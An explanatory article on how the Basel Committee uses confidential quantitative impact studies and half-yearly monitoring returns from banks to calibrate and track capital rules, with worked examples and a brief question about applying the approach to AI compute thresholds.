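# Basel Committee quantitative impact studies: setting bank rules on confidential data, and what AI thresholds could take from them

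## Bank capital rules and the purpose of an impact study

In a quantitative impact study (QIS), banks calculate what a proposed or agreed rule would require of them and report the results in confidence to their supervisors. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors that agrees standards for banks, has used these studies since the early 2000s to help choose the numbers in its rules and to check them afterwards. These numbers include minimum ratios, thresholds and percentages that represent the risk of a loan, and regulators call choosing them calibration. The Committee publishes averages and distributions from the banks' submissions, but the submissions themselves stay with the authorities.

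### The Basel Committee and the force of its standards

The Basel Committee dates from 1974. Its *Organisation and governance* page lists 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, including the European Central Bank, the People's Bank of China, the Reserve Bank of India and the Bank of England. Some countries send only their central bank. Others also send a separate national supervisor, the authority that oversees the country's banks and collects their returns for an impact study. The United States has four seats. Russia's central bank is still listed but no longer has access to the meetings.

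The Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision (GHOS) oversees the Committee. Its members are the central bank governors of the Committee's member jurisdictions and, where supervision sits outside the central bank, the heads of the supervisory authorities. The GHOS appoints the Committee's chair and endorses major decisions. In September 2010 it announced the higher capital ratios of Basel III, the package of reforms that followed the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and in December 2017 it settled the last large part of the package. A Secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel does the staff work, including the pooling and analysis of the returns. Most of its professional staff are on temporary loan from the member institutions.

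None of these bodies can order a bank to do anything. Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, the Committee's decisions "do not have legal force", but its members commit to bringing each standard into domestic law through their own rule-making by an agreed date, and to treating it as a minimum they may exceed. The Charter is not a treaty, and the Committee has no legal personality, according to the chapter *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the postcrisis international governance of banking*. Even so, countries that are not members have adopted many of its standards.

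This arrangement leads to delays. The final Basel III rules were due to start on 1 January 2023. The Basel Committee found that, by the end of September 2025, the new standards for credit risk and operational risk were in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions. The European Union applied most of the package from January 2025 through its own regulation, but postponed the market risk part twice, by a year each time, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*.

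The Committee decides by consensus, so a number that would fall heavily on one country's banks needs the agreement of that country in Basel and then of whoever makes its banking law. Few officials will agree without some idea of the number's effect at home. The Committee must also open every draft standard to public comment, normally for 90 days. But a bank that writes in to complain about the burden chooses its own figures and assumptions, while in an impact study every bank fills in the same template.

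### Capital, risk weights and the CET1 ratio

A bank funds its loans mostly with deposits and bonds, which it has to repay in full. Capital is the funding it doesn't have to repay, mainly money from shareholders and profits the bank has kept. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans, €95 billion of deposits and bonds, and €5 billion of capital. If it loses €3 billion on bad loans, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If it loses €6 billion, it can't repay all its depositors and bondholders in full.

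Common equity Tier 1 (CET1) is the capital that absorbs losses best. It consists of common shares and retained profits, after certain deductions. The rules also recognise weaker kinds of capital. Adding some of these to CET1 gives Tier 1 capital, and adding the rest gives total capital. According to the Basel Committee's *Calibrating regulatory minimum capital requirements and capital buffers* (2010), in many cases during the acute stress of the crisis, investors and trading partners saw the other components of Tier 1 as less useful for absorbing losses than common equity.

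How much capital a bank needs depends on what it owns, since a loan to a struggling property developer is more dangerous than a loan to a sound government. The rules deal with this by multiplying each asset by a risk weight, a percentage that stands for its risk, and adding up the results. The sum is the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA), and the CET1 ratio compares capital with that sum:

RWA = sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

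CET1 ratio = CET1 capital ÷ RWA

Suppose the bank's €100 billion of loans all carry a risk weight of 50%, which gives €50 billion of RWA. At a required ratio of 7%, the bank needs €3.5 billion of CET1 capital. If all €5 billion of its capital counts as CET1, its ratio is 10% and it meets the requirement.

The 7% comes from the table that accompanied the 2010 agreement, the BIS's *Calibration of the Capital Framework*, where it is the sum of a 4.5% minimum and a 2.5% "conservation buffer". A bank must meet the minimum at all times. The buffer is meant to absorb losses during a downturn so that the bank stays above the minimum. The largest and most interconnected banks, the global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), hold a further 1% to 2.5%.

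The 7% alone, though, is a poor measure of how strict the rules are. If the risk weight in the example rises from 50% to 60%, RWA rises to €60 billion and the capital requirement rises by a fifth to €4.2 billion, even though the required ratio is still 7%. If the risk weight stays at 50% but a tighter definition of capital counts only €4 billion of the bank's €5 billion, the bank's ratio drops from 10% to 8% although it has lost no money. Anyone calibrating the required ratio, the risk weights or the definition of capital therefore has to know how the other two are changing.

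Banks do not all determine their risk weights in the same way. Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank may use a standardised approach, in which the rule fixes the weights or the formula. For some kinds of risk, it may instead use an internal model, its own method of estimating risk, if its supervisor approves. For loans, such a model typically uses the bank's estimates of how likely a borrower is to default and how much of the loan the bank would then lose. Countries may leave internal models out of their law altogether and still comply with the Basel standard.

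The method used to calculate RWA can affect a bank's capital requirement more than the ratio does. The same standard gives the example of an imaginary bank with RWA of 140 under the standardised approaches and 76 under its own approaches. For one class of its assets, the figures are 32 and 5. At a ratio of 7%, the bank would need capital of 9.8 under the standardised approaches and 5.3 under its own. The Committee limits this gap with the output floor, which stops a bank's RWA from falling below 72.5% of the standardised figure. For this bank, the floor is 101.5, which raises the capital requirement from 5.3 to 7.1.

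### Why published accounts are not enough

The Basel Committee needs more than the information banks publish, mainly because a proposed rule calls for figures that no bank yet reports. Suppose the Committee considers making the risk weight of a mortgage depend on the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A bank's annual report gives its total mortgage lending, but to find the effect of the proposal, the mortgages have to be sorted by that ratio. Only the bank can do this, and it may never have had a reason to do it before.

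In its *Methodology of Basel III monitoring analyses* (2025), the Basel Committee concedes that banks, too, have difficulty assessing the exact effect of rules that are not yet fully in force, and that they may approximate where an accurate answer would cost too much. Some cannot supply all the data. The Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) covers 101 large, internationally active banks, but its estimate of what the final Basel III rules would add to capital requirements includes only 85 of them. The ratios that banks already publish are not a consistent starting point either, because countries adopt the standards at different times and with their own changes. As a result, two banks that both publish a ratio of 13% may have calculated it under different rules.

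Commercial secrecy is the other obstacle. Where a bank uses internal models, the effect of a new rule depends on the bank's own risk estimates, and these show which borrowers it trusts and, by implication, how it prices their loans. The Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook, in a section headed *Proprietary and Confidential Information* (2008), defines information as proprietary if sharing it with competitors would make a bank's investment in its products or systems less valuable. It adds that customer information is often confidential under a legal agreement, which limits what the bank should disclose about its methods, parameter estimates and data.

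Banks have an interest in drawing that boundary generously. When regulators proposed more detailed public disclosures on operational risk, and on the risk that a trading partner's credit worsens, the British banks' association objected that some of the detail would reveal sensitive parameters and components of models, as UK Finance's *The updating of Pillar 3 disclosure requirements* sets out. The Basel Committee also accepts the principle, and its own disclosure standard seeks a balance between meaningful publication and the protection of proprietary information. Confidential returns let supervisors see the detail while the public sees only the aggregate. The drawback is that outsiders cannot redo the calculations. The Committee tells researchers that the terms of the exercise prevent it from giving them anything more detailed than what is on its website.

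### How safe, how costly, and whether banks are moving

A capital requirement such as 7% raises three separate questions: how much capital a bank needs to be safe, what the rule would cost banks as they stand today, and whether banks are moving as intended once the number is agreed. Arguments about bank capital often mix these questions up, and much of the confusion about impact studies comes from expecting them to settle how much capital is safe.

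Safety depends on losses, which a return for an ordinary December does not contain. In 2010 the Committee set up a separate working group to study them, using an approach it called "top-down". Seven countries took their banks' yearly profits and losses over periods of 5 to 29 years, divided each by the bank's RWA, and looked at the worst results. The reasoning was that creditors will regard a bank as viable if it could survive a loss so large that banks have rarely suffered one. Across the samples of large banks, the median loss at the 99th percentile, which only one yearly result in a hundred exceeded, was about 4% of RWA. The samples differed widely. The 99th-percentile result was a small profit in one and a loss of 8.66% of RWA in another.

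The evidence for the buffer on top of the minimum came from losses in crises and from stress tests, which project what a severe downturn would do to banks. Hirtle (2011) describes this step plainly in *Using Crisis Losses to Calibrate a Regulatory Capital Buffer*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The evidence alone could not determine the buffer's size, because someone still had to decide whether banks should be able to survive a typical crisis or the worst on record. The working group left that judgement to its superiors, remarking that no single approach is correct.

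The group described the impact study of the time as "bottom up", meaning that it examined how the proposed reforms would affect individual banks. The usual measure of that effect is the change in minimum required capital (MRC), the amount of capital a bank must hold under a given set of rules. In the example above, raising the risk weight from 50% to 60% increased MRC by 20%. Another measure is the shortfall, the amount of capital banks would still need to find. The two can differ widely because most banks hold more capital than the rules require. Alves (2026), in *Basileia III*, reports the latest results, for the end of 2025. Fully applying the final Basel III rules would raise the Tier 1 requirement of large international banks by 2.2% on average, but these banks reported a total shortfall of only €1.2 billion. Their average CET1 ratio would fall from 13.9% to 13.6%.

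Six months earlier the estimated rise in MRC had been 1.7%, and the Committee attributes the difference mainly to a wider sample of banks. The effect also varies by region. In the mid-2025 figures, the final rules raised requirements by 1.0% in Europe and 3.9% outside Europe and the Americas, but lowered them by 1.7% in the Americas. Because the Committee works by consensus, these regional differences may well matter more than the average.

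"Cost" here means only the extra capital that the rules would require if banks changed nothing about their business, an assumption known as a static balance sheet. The Committee expects the real effect to be smaller, since banks do adjust. The definition leaves out more expensive loans, lost lending and the benefit of avoiding a crisis. In 2010 the Committee had another group weigh those long-term costs and benefits.

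Banks now submit comparable returns to the Committee's monitoring exercise every half-year, so the results also show how banks are changing over time. Among large international banks that have reported throughout, CET1 capital rose from €1,203 billion in June 2011 to €3,029 billion in June 2025, an increase of 152%. The reformers wanted capital to rise, but it is harder to say how much of the increase the rules caused. Profit that a bank keeps counts as CET1 capital, and profits after tax in the first half of 2025 were the highest in the series.

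An impact study can still give limited help with the question of safety, by restating past losses as a share of RWA under the new rules. The working group had measured past losses against RWA as the old rules defined them, knowing that the reforms would change RWA considerably. A loss of €4 billion at a bank with €100 billion of RWA is 4%. If the same assets come to €125 billion of RWA under the new rules, the same loss is 3.2%. Only a study in which banks recalculate their RWA can provide the new RWA figure, but the size of the loss has to come from the historical record.

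Rules for advanced AI have also begun to depend on single numbers. A compute threshold, for example, applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Could frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, supply confidential data as banks do? And would that data help to show at what point models become dangerous, or only how many models and companies a given threshold would cover?

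## The half-yearly monitoring exercise: from a bank's return to a published average

A bank that takes part in the Basel Committee's monitoring exercise completes an Excel workbook twice a year, for the end of June and the end of December. About nine months later, its figures appear as a small part of a published average. The Committee's *Instructions for Basel III monitoring* (2026), dated 2 July, set out the procedure for the end-June 2026 round. Most of the document's more than 130 pages define what a bank should enter in each cell.

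### Filling in the workbook

The Committee posts the workbook on its website for information only. A bank must use the copy it gets from its national supervisor, because each supervisor adjusts the workbook to its country's rules. The structure stays the same everywhere so that the Secretariat can pool the results. Banks calculate their existing requirements under national law. In marked parts of the workbook, they also calculate what the final Basel III standards would require, even if those standards don't yet apply to them.

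Separate worksheets cover overall capital requirements, loans, market risk, operational risk, liquidity and other subjects, and a supervisor may tell a bank to complete only some of them. The colour of each cell shows who should fill it in. The bank must complete the yellow cells. Most green cells are for extra information that the bank gives if its supervisor wants it or if the bank is able to provide it. The supervisor completes the pink cells. White and orange cells contain formulas and checks, which nobody may change because the Secretariat may be unable to validate an altered workbook or combine it with the others.

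If a check shows "Warning" or "Fail", the bank has to correct the entries behind it. Checks like these can catch figures that contradict each other, but a wrong figure that fits with the rest will pass.

Banks complete the workbook on a "best-efforts" basis. They may estimate, but the Basel Committee asks for a separate note where a bank's method differs materially from the one it will eventually use. A bank that has no figure must leave the cell empty, without typing "na" or inventing a number to clear an error message. An empty yellow cell can exclude the bank from some or all of the analyses, so banks that want to be included have a reason to estimate.

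The reporting date is also approximate. Japanese banks use the end of March for the June round and the end of September for the December round, and Canadian banks use the end of April and the end of October, to match their financial years. An average "as of 30 June" therefore includes some balance sheets from two or three months earlier.

### Who sees a bank's figures

A bank sends the workbook to its national supervisor, not directly to the Committee or its Secretariat, and the supervisor forwards the relevant data to the Secretariat. A bank that doesn't understand a definition also asks its supervisor, and supervisors coordinate their replies through the Secretariat so that banks in different countries get the same answer.

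Before forwarding a return, the supervisor works with the bank on its quality and completeness. The Basel Committee puts particular weight on reconciling the return with data that supervisors already hold from regular reporting. Supervisors can check a bank's current capital and RWA this way, but not its RWA under a rule that is not yet in force, because no other record of that figure exists. They can only judge whether the figure is plausible for a bank of that kind, even though such hypothetical figures are the main reason for running an impact study.

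In the instructions, the Committee commits to treating individual bank data as strictly confidential and not attributing them to individual banks. Banks must also avoid revealing their identity in free-text answers, which suggests that some people who handle the returns are not supposed to know which bank submitted them.

The bank, its own supervisor and the Secretariat certainly have access to bank-level data. It is less clear whether supervisors can see the returns of banks in other countries. The Basel Committee lists some national officials as members of an "analysis team" that supported the Secretariat, and they presumably worked with more than their own country's data. It is unclear from the published terms whether these officials could identify the banks.

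Sending everything through the supervisor appeals to banks because they disclose their figures to an authority that already knows their business and can already demand information from them. They do not have to trust a foreign body with direct access to their records. But the quality of the average then depends on how careful some two dozen national authorities are, and a mistake by one of them can affect a whole country's figures at once.

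### From separate returns to one average

To calculate an average, the Secretariat treats all the banks in the sample as if they were one large bank, which it calls a composite bank. It adds up their capital, adds up their RWA, and divides:

average CET1 ratio = sum of all banks' CET1 capital ÷ sum of all banks' RWA

The effect of a rule is the percentage change in MRC:

change in MRC = (MRC under the revised rules − MRC under the baseline) ÷ MRC under the baseline

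The baseline is normally the rules that each bank's own country applies at the reporting date. A bank's MRC is mainly its RWA multiplied by a target ratio that includes the conservation buffer and any G-SIB surcharge. The Committee makes some adjustments for expected losses and leaves out Pillar 2 requirements, the additional capital that supervisors may demand of individual banks.

Suppose the sample consists of a large bank, A, and a smaller one, B. Both must have a CET1 ratio of 7%. A new rule slightly reduces the RWA of Bank A, which has safe borrowers, and raises the RWA of Bank B by a fifth. In billions of euros:

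| | Bank A | Bank B | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| CET1 capital | 104 | 16 | 120 |
| RWA, baseline | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| RWA, revised rules | 780 | 240 | 1,020 |
| CET1 ratio, baseline | 13.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| CET1 ratio, revised rules | 13.3% | 6.7% | 11.8% |
| MRC, baseline | 56.0 | 14.0 | 70.0 |
| MRC, revised rules | 54.6 | 16.8 | 71.4 |
| Change in MRC | −2.5% | +20.0% | +2.0% |
| Shortfall | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

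The published result would be an increase of 2%, even though the rule slightly benefits one bank and is a serious problem for the other. A simple average of the two changes would be 8.75%. The composite figure is the right one for judging how much capital the banking system as a whole needs, but it doesn't show how the rule affects a typical bank.

The shortfall shows some of what the average hides, because the Secretariat calculates it bank by bank and never sets one bank's surplus against another's deficit:

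total shortfall = sum, over all banks, of (required capital − actual capital), counting only the banks where this is positive

Bank A has €49.4 billion more capital than it needs and Bank B has €0.8 billion too little. Together they have a surplus of €48.6 billion, but Bank A has no duty to share its capital with Bank B, so the total shortfall is €0.8 billion.

A bank can also fall short on several kinds of capital at once, and the Basel Committee avoids double-counting the shortfalls. In its example, a bank lacks €40 billion of CET1 capital, a further €20 billion to meet the Tier 1 requirement and a further €25 billion to meet the total capital requirement. If it raises €42 billion of CET1, the first gap closes and the remaining €2 billion reduces the second to €18 billion.

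A second capital rule complicates the calculation of MRC. The leverage ratio divides a bank's Tier 1 capital by its total exposures, without risk weights, and must be at least 3%. A bank has to satisfy both this rule and the risk-based rules, so it needs the higher of the two amounts of capital. If the leverage ratio requires €5 billion and the risk-based rules require €4 billion, the leverage ratio adds €1 billion. If a reform then raises the risk-based requirement to €4.6 billion, the leverage ratio adds only €0.4 billion and the bank still needs €5 billion. The Committee's charts would show an increase of €0.6 billion from the risk-based rules and a decrease of €0.6 billion from the leverage ratio, although the leverage ratio requirement has not changed.

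This is the main reason the headline figures are lower than the increases in risk-based requirements. For mid-2025, the Basel Committee estimated that the final standards would raise large international banks' risk-based requirements by 2.6% of their minimum required capital. The leverage ratio offset 0.9 percentage points of that, leaving a total increase of 1.7%. For the other banks in the sample, the increase fell from 3.4% to 0.8%.

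Gaps in the returns push the estimated change towards zero. If a bank can't supply data on a new rule for market risk or securitisations, for example, the Basel Committee assumes the bank's RWA for that risk would stay the same. It also scales down part of the market-risk figures, because several G-SIBs have used very cautious assumptions in their returns. Both choices are defensible, but they mean the published average includes some of the Committee's own estimates.

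### The sample and the baseline

The Committee reports separately on Group 1 banks, which are internationally active and have more than €3 billion of Tier 1 capital, and Group 2 banks, which are all the others. For each group it uses both an unbalanced and a balanced sample. The unbalanced sample includes every bank that supplied usable data for a given date, so its membership changes. The balanced sample includes only banks that have reported throughout the period shown, often since June 2011. When two banks in the sample merge, the Committee keeps their separate figures from before the merger.

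The unbalanced sample is larger but poor at showing change. According to Alves, Group 1 banks had total assets of €69.2 trillion at the end of 2025, compared with €58.9 trillion six months earlier. Banks do not grow by 17% in half a year, and the Committee had widened its sample, so most of the increase must come from banks that were not in the earlier total.

A balanced sample avoids this, but it excludes any bank that failed or stopped reporting, even from the years when it did report. If weaker banks are more likely to drop out, the sample will look healthier over time than the sector as a whole. The sample may also miss trouble at banks outside it, some of which, the Basel Committee remarks, had falls in liquidity during a period of turmoil that the banks in the sample did not.

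Past figures for a balanced sample also change between reports. The Basel Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 31 December 2024* (2025) gave Group 1 banks €1,357 billion of CET1 capital in June 2011, but the next report gave €1,203 billion for the same month. The figures differ because the Committee converts the whole series into euros at the latest exchange rates, and because the set of banks with a complete record changes. The growth rate changed much less, from 146% to 152%, so it is the safer figure to quote.

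All the impact estimates also assume a static balance sheet, so they ignore any profits, asset sales or closures of business lines between the reporting date and the start of the rule. In the example above, Bank B could close its €0.8 billion shortfall by keeping one good year's profits or by cutting its lending a little. The Basel Committee therefore warns against comparing its results with industry estimates, which often include forecasts and the steps that managers expect to take. The static assumption has the advantage that a bank cannot choose a gloomy forecast.

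These calculations hold the balance sheet fixed, but the baseline changes when a country adopts the final rules. Those rules become the current rules for its banks, and the measured impact for credit risk and operational risk falls to zero. Banks in the European Union first reported this way in mid-2025, for everything except market risk. The estimated impact for Europe was 1.0%, compared with 2.5% in the previous report. Most of the change European banks were facing had moved into the baseline, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean they found the rules easier to meet.

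Once a country adopts the final rules, the Committee calculates the impact using that country's version instead of the Basel text. If a legislature softens a requirement while adopting it, the calculation leaves out the difference between the softened rule and the international standard. An impact close to zero therefore shows that a country has finished changing its rules, but is little evidence of how closely it followed the standard.

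### Keeping banks anonymous

The Committee protects banks' identities mainly by publishing results for only a few broad groups. It distinguishes Group 1, Group 2 and the G-SIBs, and divides some results among three regions. The mid-2025 impact analysis for Group 1 included 28 banks from Europe, 13 from the Americas and 44 from the rest of the world.

A published average or total can reveal a single bank's figure. If an average covers two banks, each can use its own figure to work out the other's. If one bank is much larger than the rest of its group, the group's total is a good estimate of that bank's figure, however many small banks the group contains. Statistical agencies commonly suppress a figure when too few firms contribute to it or when one firm dominates it. In explaining how it presents its results, the Basel Committee gives no minimum number of banks, but it says it uses box plots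 for some analyses to preserve confidentiality.

A box plot shows how widely the banks' values vary, which an average hides, without showing every bank. A line marks the median, a box covers the middle half of the banks, and thin lines usually extend to the lowest and highest values. Confidentiality is weakest at these two ends, where the plot shows the actual value for a single unnamed bank. Someone might be able to guess which bank it is by comparing that value with the ratios that banks publish. For one measure of liquidity, the Basel Committee treats every ratio above 400% as 400%, so the banks with the highest ratios do not stand out.

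The Committee refuses to give researchers data finer than the aggregates, but it has made the aggregates easier to use. Since October 2025, users have been able to download the data behind its online charts (Basel Committee, *Basel III risk-based capital ratios increase*, 2025).

### The latest results

The Basel Committee published its mid-2025 results in March 2026. They cover 150 banks, 101 in Group 1 (including 29 G-SIBs) and 49 in Group 2. The end-2025 results followed on 23 September 2026. The table gives the main figures for Group 1. The figures for the first two dates come from the March report. Those for the last date come from Alves, except the G-SIB figure, which comes from Mok (2026), *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025*.

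| Group 1 banks | End-2024 | Mid-2025 | End-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Tier 1 MRC under the final rules | +2.8% | +1.7% | +2.2% |
| The same, G-SIBs only | +0.9% | +0.4% | +1.8% |
| CET1 ratio, current rules | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| CET1 ratio, final rules | 13.5% | 13.4% | 13.6% |
| Capital shortfall, final rules | €2.4bn | €0.8bn | €1.2bn |
| Leverage ratio | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | 134.1% | 135.0% | 136.6% |
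| Net stable funding ratio | 122.8% | 123.8% | 123.3% |

The first of the two liquidity ratios measures whether a bank could survive a short run on its funds, and the second measures whether it has enough stable funding for its longer-term assets. Both have a minimum of 100%. At the end of 2024, three banks were below the minimum on the first ratio, by a total of €18.3 billion, and by mid-2025 none were.

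The 1.8% for G-SIBs is the highest since 2023, according to Mok. The movements in the first two rows deserve less confidence than the rest of the table. An average like this can rise by half a percentage point mainly because different banks took part, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of a rule.

The long series are more informative because they show changes that a single study before the reforms could not have shown. In mid-2011, operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems, accounted for 8.6% of the capital that Group 1 banks needed. By the end of 2016, the share had risen to 18.1%. The Basel Committee attributes the rise largely to the surge in such losses during and after the financial crisis, which fed into the models that banks then used. The share has since fallen to 15.2% as those losses have receded into the past. No change in the required ratio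 caused these shifts.

### One date, three estimates

The Committee first published its results for the end of 2024 on 23 October 2025. Finadium's *BIS reports mixed results across capital and liquidity ratios in H2 2024* preserves the original text, in which the final rules would raise the Tier 1 minimum required capital of Group 1 banks by 2.1%, up from 1.8% six months earlier. Risk.net's *Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%* reported that the projected impact had increased again, based on data from 84 banks.

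On 18 November the Basel Committee reissued the results after one jurisdiction sent in corrected data. The estimated impact was now 1.4%, a third lower than first published. The correction turned a rise from the earlier estimate of 1.8% into a fall. The Committee did not name the jurisdiction or explain what had been wrong.

A single country can move the average this much because the average is weighted by size. If a country's banks account for a fifth of all the required capital in the sample, an error of 3.5 percentage points in their estimated increase moves the average by 0.7 points. For a country with a tenth of the total, the error would have to be 7 points to have the same effect. The mistake went undetected through the workbook's checks, the supervisor's review and the Secretariat's pooling.

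Four months later, the March 2026 report changed the estimate again. It puts the impact at the end of 2024 at 2.8%, twice the corrected figure, and shows a capital shortfall of €2.4 billion for the Group 1 banks that had reported none. The Basel Committee's *Basel III liquidity indicators increase slightly* (2026) gives two general reasons why earlier values may differ: some banks had updated their data, and the Committee had begun to include additional national requirements. It does not give the share of the change that came from each.

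When the Committee announced its next result in March, it said the impact had decreased to 1.7%, "driven by implementation progress". That is a clear fall from the restated 2.8%, but a rise from the 1.4% that had been on its website since November. The restated figure is the better comparison because it uses the same definitions as the new one, but someone who had followed only the headlines would think the impact had risen.

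The error did little damage, because the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision had settled the rules in 2017 and no number in them depended on an estimate made in 2025. The Committee also deserves some credit for correcting the figure openly within four weeks. But the episode gives a rough idea of how precise these averages are. Successive estimates for the same date were 2.1%, 1.4% and 2.8%, so it would be unwise to base an argument on a difference of half a point. Because the bank-level data are confidential, only the authorities and the banks could have discovered the error.

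### Voluntary and compulsory returns

Banks take part in the Committee's exercise voluntarily, but coverage of large banks is very high, and in some countries it is complete. Banks have reason to cooperate because their own supervisor asks them to and their figures may influence a rule they will have to follow. Coverage of smaller, domestic banks, which have less at stake in the Basel rules, is lower and varies from country to country.

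Participation has fallen, from 176 banks in the end-2024 results to 150 in the mid-2025 results, with 15 fewer in Group 1 and 10 fewer in Group 2 by the Committee's count. The Basel Committee had already noted in 2025 that banks were supplying data from regular supervisory reporting at a fairly stable rate, but that fewer were providing data on the final Basel III rules, especially in Group 2. This makes sense because working out a hypothetical requirement is expensive, and banks have less incentive to do it once the rule is final and lobbying over it is pointless.

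A voluntary sample can also be biased, even if it is large. Banks that expect to lose from a rule have the strongest motive to report, which would push the average up. Banks with poor data systems may be unable to report, and if those banks also have the most work to do to comply, the average will be too low. The Committee publishes too little to show which effect is stronger.

When the Covid-19 pandemic began, the Committee cancelled the June 2020 collection to give banks and supervisors time for more urgent work. It reused the December 2019 returns, updating them where it could from regular supervisory reports, which were still coming in.

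The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates banking rules and supervision, instead made its own Basel III monitoring exercise compulsory. This requires reluctant banks to take part, but it can't make an estimate of a hypothetical requirement more accurate. The EBA has since moved to data from regular reporting. On 23 March 2026 it published a dashboard on the EU's new capital rules that replaces its former monitoring report, according to Mondo Visione's *The European Banking Sector Enters Period Of Geopolitical Uncertainty* (2026).

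Regular reporting has advantages once a rule is law, because every bank must file, the definitions are binding, and the supervisor can use its ordinary powers to follow up a suspicious figure. But an authority that relied on regular reports alone would have to set a rule's numbers before it could learn their effect. In practice, the Committee's exercise mixes the two sources, since its results also use data from compulsory national collections.

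### Adding a new risk: the cryptoasset worksheet

The workbook also lets the Committee gather information about activities that are new to banks, most clearly cryptoassets such as bitcoin. The Committee's September 2022 monitoring report included a study by Renzo Corrias, a member of the Secretariat, that used a dataset of banks' exposures to cryptoassets, described in the study's title as novel. By 2026 the workbook had a separate worksheet for cryptoassets, tied to a standard the Committee published in July 2024.

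The first part of the worksheet covers business that normally creates no capital requirement. A bank that stores or manages bitcoin for customers, or helps them trade it, reports the value involved and names the five largest cryptoassets in each activity. The second part covers money the bank owes, such as deposits from companies that issue stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value. A bank also reports any tokens it has issued.

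In the third part, the bank lists the exposures for which it does need capital, using up to 999 rows, one for each combination of asset, instrument and activity. For each row, the bank states whether, in its best judgement, the asset meets four conditions in the standard. An ordinary asset in tokenised form that meets all four belongs in Group 1a, and a stablecoin that meets them belongs in Group 1b. (These groups are unrelated to the Group 1 and Group 2 banks.) An asset that fails any condition goes into Group 2a if it passes a separate test for hedging, and otherwise into Group 2b. The standard limits a bank's total exposure to Group 2 assets.

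The bank must also explain in words why an asset failed, which lets supervisors test the rule's definitions as well as its numbers. If several banks hold the same stablecoin and disagree about whether it meets the conditions, either the wording is unclear or some of the banks are reading it generously. The Basel Committee expanded its public dashboard in March 2026 to show how banks have answered.

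Banks can select "other" and describe any asset, instrument or activity that is missing from the menus. The worksheet also has a column for exposures that fall outside the cryptoasset standard, such as loans to crypto exchanges or to customers who want to buy cryptoassets. The Basel Committee can therefore see such lending grow before it writes any special rule for it. However, the data are less comparable because banks have to interpret for themselves which activity an exposure belongs to, and two banks may put the same business in different rows.

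## Basel II, 2002–2006: one scaling factor and the studies behind it

In the early 2000s, banks still calculated their capital requirements under Basel I, the Committee's 1988 accord. It required total capital of at least 8% of RWA and used only a few risk weights. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100% whether the company was thriving or nearly bankrupt, and a mortgage generally had a weight of 50%. A bank could therefore lend to riskier companies, at higher interest, without needing more capital. According to the Basel Committee's *Overview Paper for the Impact Study* (2002), the old accord also encouraged deals whose sole benefit was a lower capital requirement.

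Its replacement, Basel II, would let large banks use internal models to work out the risk of their loans. The Committee wanted this to shift required capital from safe loans to risky ones, and said it intended no material change in the minimum capital of the banking system as a whole. But it also wanted the more advanced methods to require less capital, so that banks had a reason to invest in them.

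These two aims conflict. Suppose the banks that use internal models account for 90% of required capital. If their requirement falls by 5%, the requirement for all other banks has to rise by 45% to keep the total unchanged.

The Committee aimed to keep total required capital at its existing level, and used the data banks submitted for the impact studies to estimate how much the new rules would raise or lower it.

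### From a bank's estimates to a capital requirement

Basel II offered three ways to calculate the capital a bank had to hold against a loan. The standardised approach was a more detailed version of Basel I. In the foundation approach, the bank estimated the probability that a borrower would default within a year (PD), and the rules set the other inputs. In the advanced approach, the bank also estimated the share of the loan it would lose after a default, the loss given default (LGD), and the amount the borrower would owe at default. For mortgages and other retail loans, a bank that used its own estimates had to estimate all three.

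The Committee then fixed the formula that turns these estimates into capital. The Deutsche Bundesbank's *New capital requirements for credit institutions (Basel II)* (2004) gives the version for retail loans. For each euro lent:

capital = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)] − PD × LGD

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R measures how strongly borrowers' finances move together, and the Committee set it at 0.15 for mortgages. The first half of the formula gives the annual loss that, under the model, would be exceeded only once in a thousand years. The second half subtracts the loss in an average year.

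If a bank's mortgages have a PD of 1% and an LGD of 20%, about 11% of the borrowers default in the very bad year and the bank loses €2.20 per €100 lent. Subtracting the average loss of €0.20 leaves a capital requirement of €2.00, or a risk weight of 25%. Under Basel I, the requirement was €4.00. The Basel II requirement drops to about €1.25 if the bank estimates the PD at 0.5%. With the PD still at 1%, an LGD estimate of 40% doubles the requirement to €4.00. So the total capital requirement under Basel II depended both on the Committee's formula and on thousands of estimates that only the banks could make.

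### QIS 3: the first test of the whole package

The Basel Committee launched its third impact study on 1 October 2002 and asked for returns by 20 December. The study was its first chance to measure the impact of a complete set of proposals. More than 350 banks in 43 countries filled in a workbook, and those that planned to use only the simpler methods could ask for a shorter one. The Committee had to reissue the workbook after the launch because some of its links and formulas were wrong.

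Few banks could yet do the harder calculations. The Basel Committee's *Supplementary Information on QIS3* (2003) gives results from 365 banks for the standardised approach, 159 for the foundation approach and 74 for the advanced approach. There was therefore the least evidence on the method that the largest banks were most likely to use. The table gives the average changes from Basel I for large banks in the G10, the group of 13 countries that then made up the Committee.

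| Large G10 banks, QIS 3 | Standardised | Foundation | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | +1% | −9% | −14% |
| Residential mortgages | −27% | −53% | −58% |
| All credit risk | 0% | −7% | −13% |
| Operational risk (percentage points added to the total) | +10 | +10 | +11 |
| Total requirement | +11% | +3% | −2% |

Basel II added a separate requirement for operational risk, which Basel I did not have. Under the advanced approach, this almost offset the fall in the requirement for credit risk, so the total capital requirement barely changed. That suited the Committee's aim, although results could differ greatly between a bank with many mortgages and one with many credit cards.

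The study led to changes in the proposal. The Committee lowered the standardised risk weight for mortgages to 35%, eased the treatment of some overdue loans, and added another way to calculate operational risk, according to *QIS3 results released by Basel Committee*. The figures in the table include these changes.

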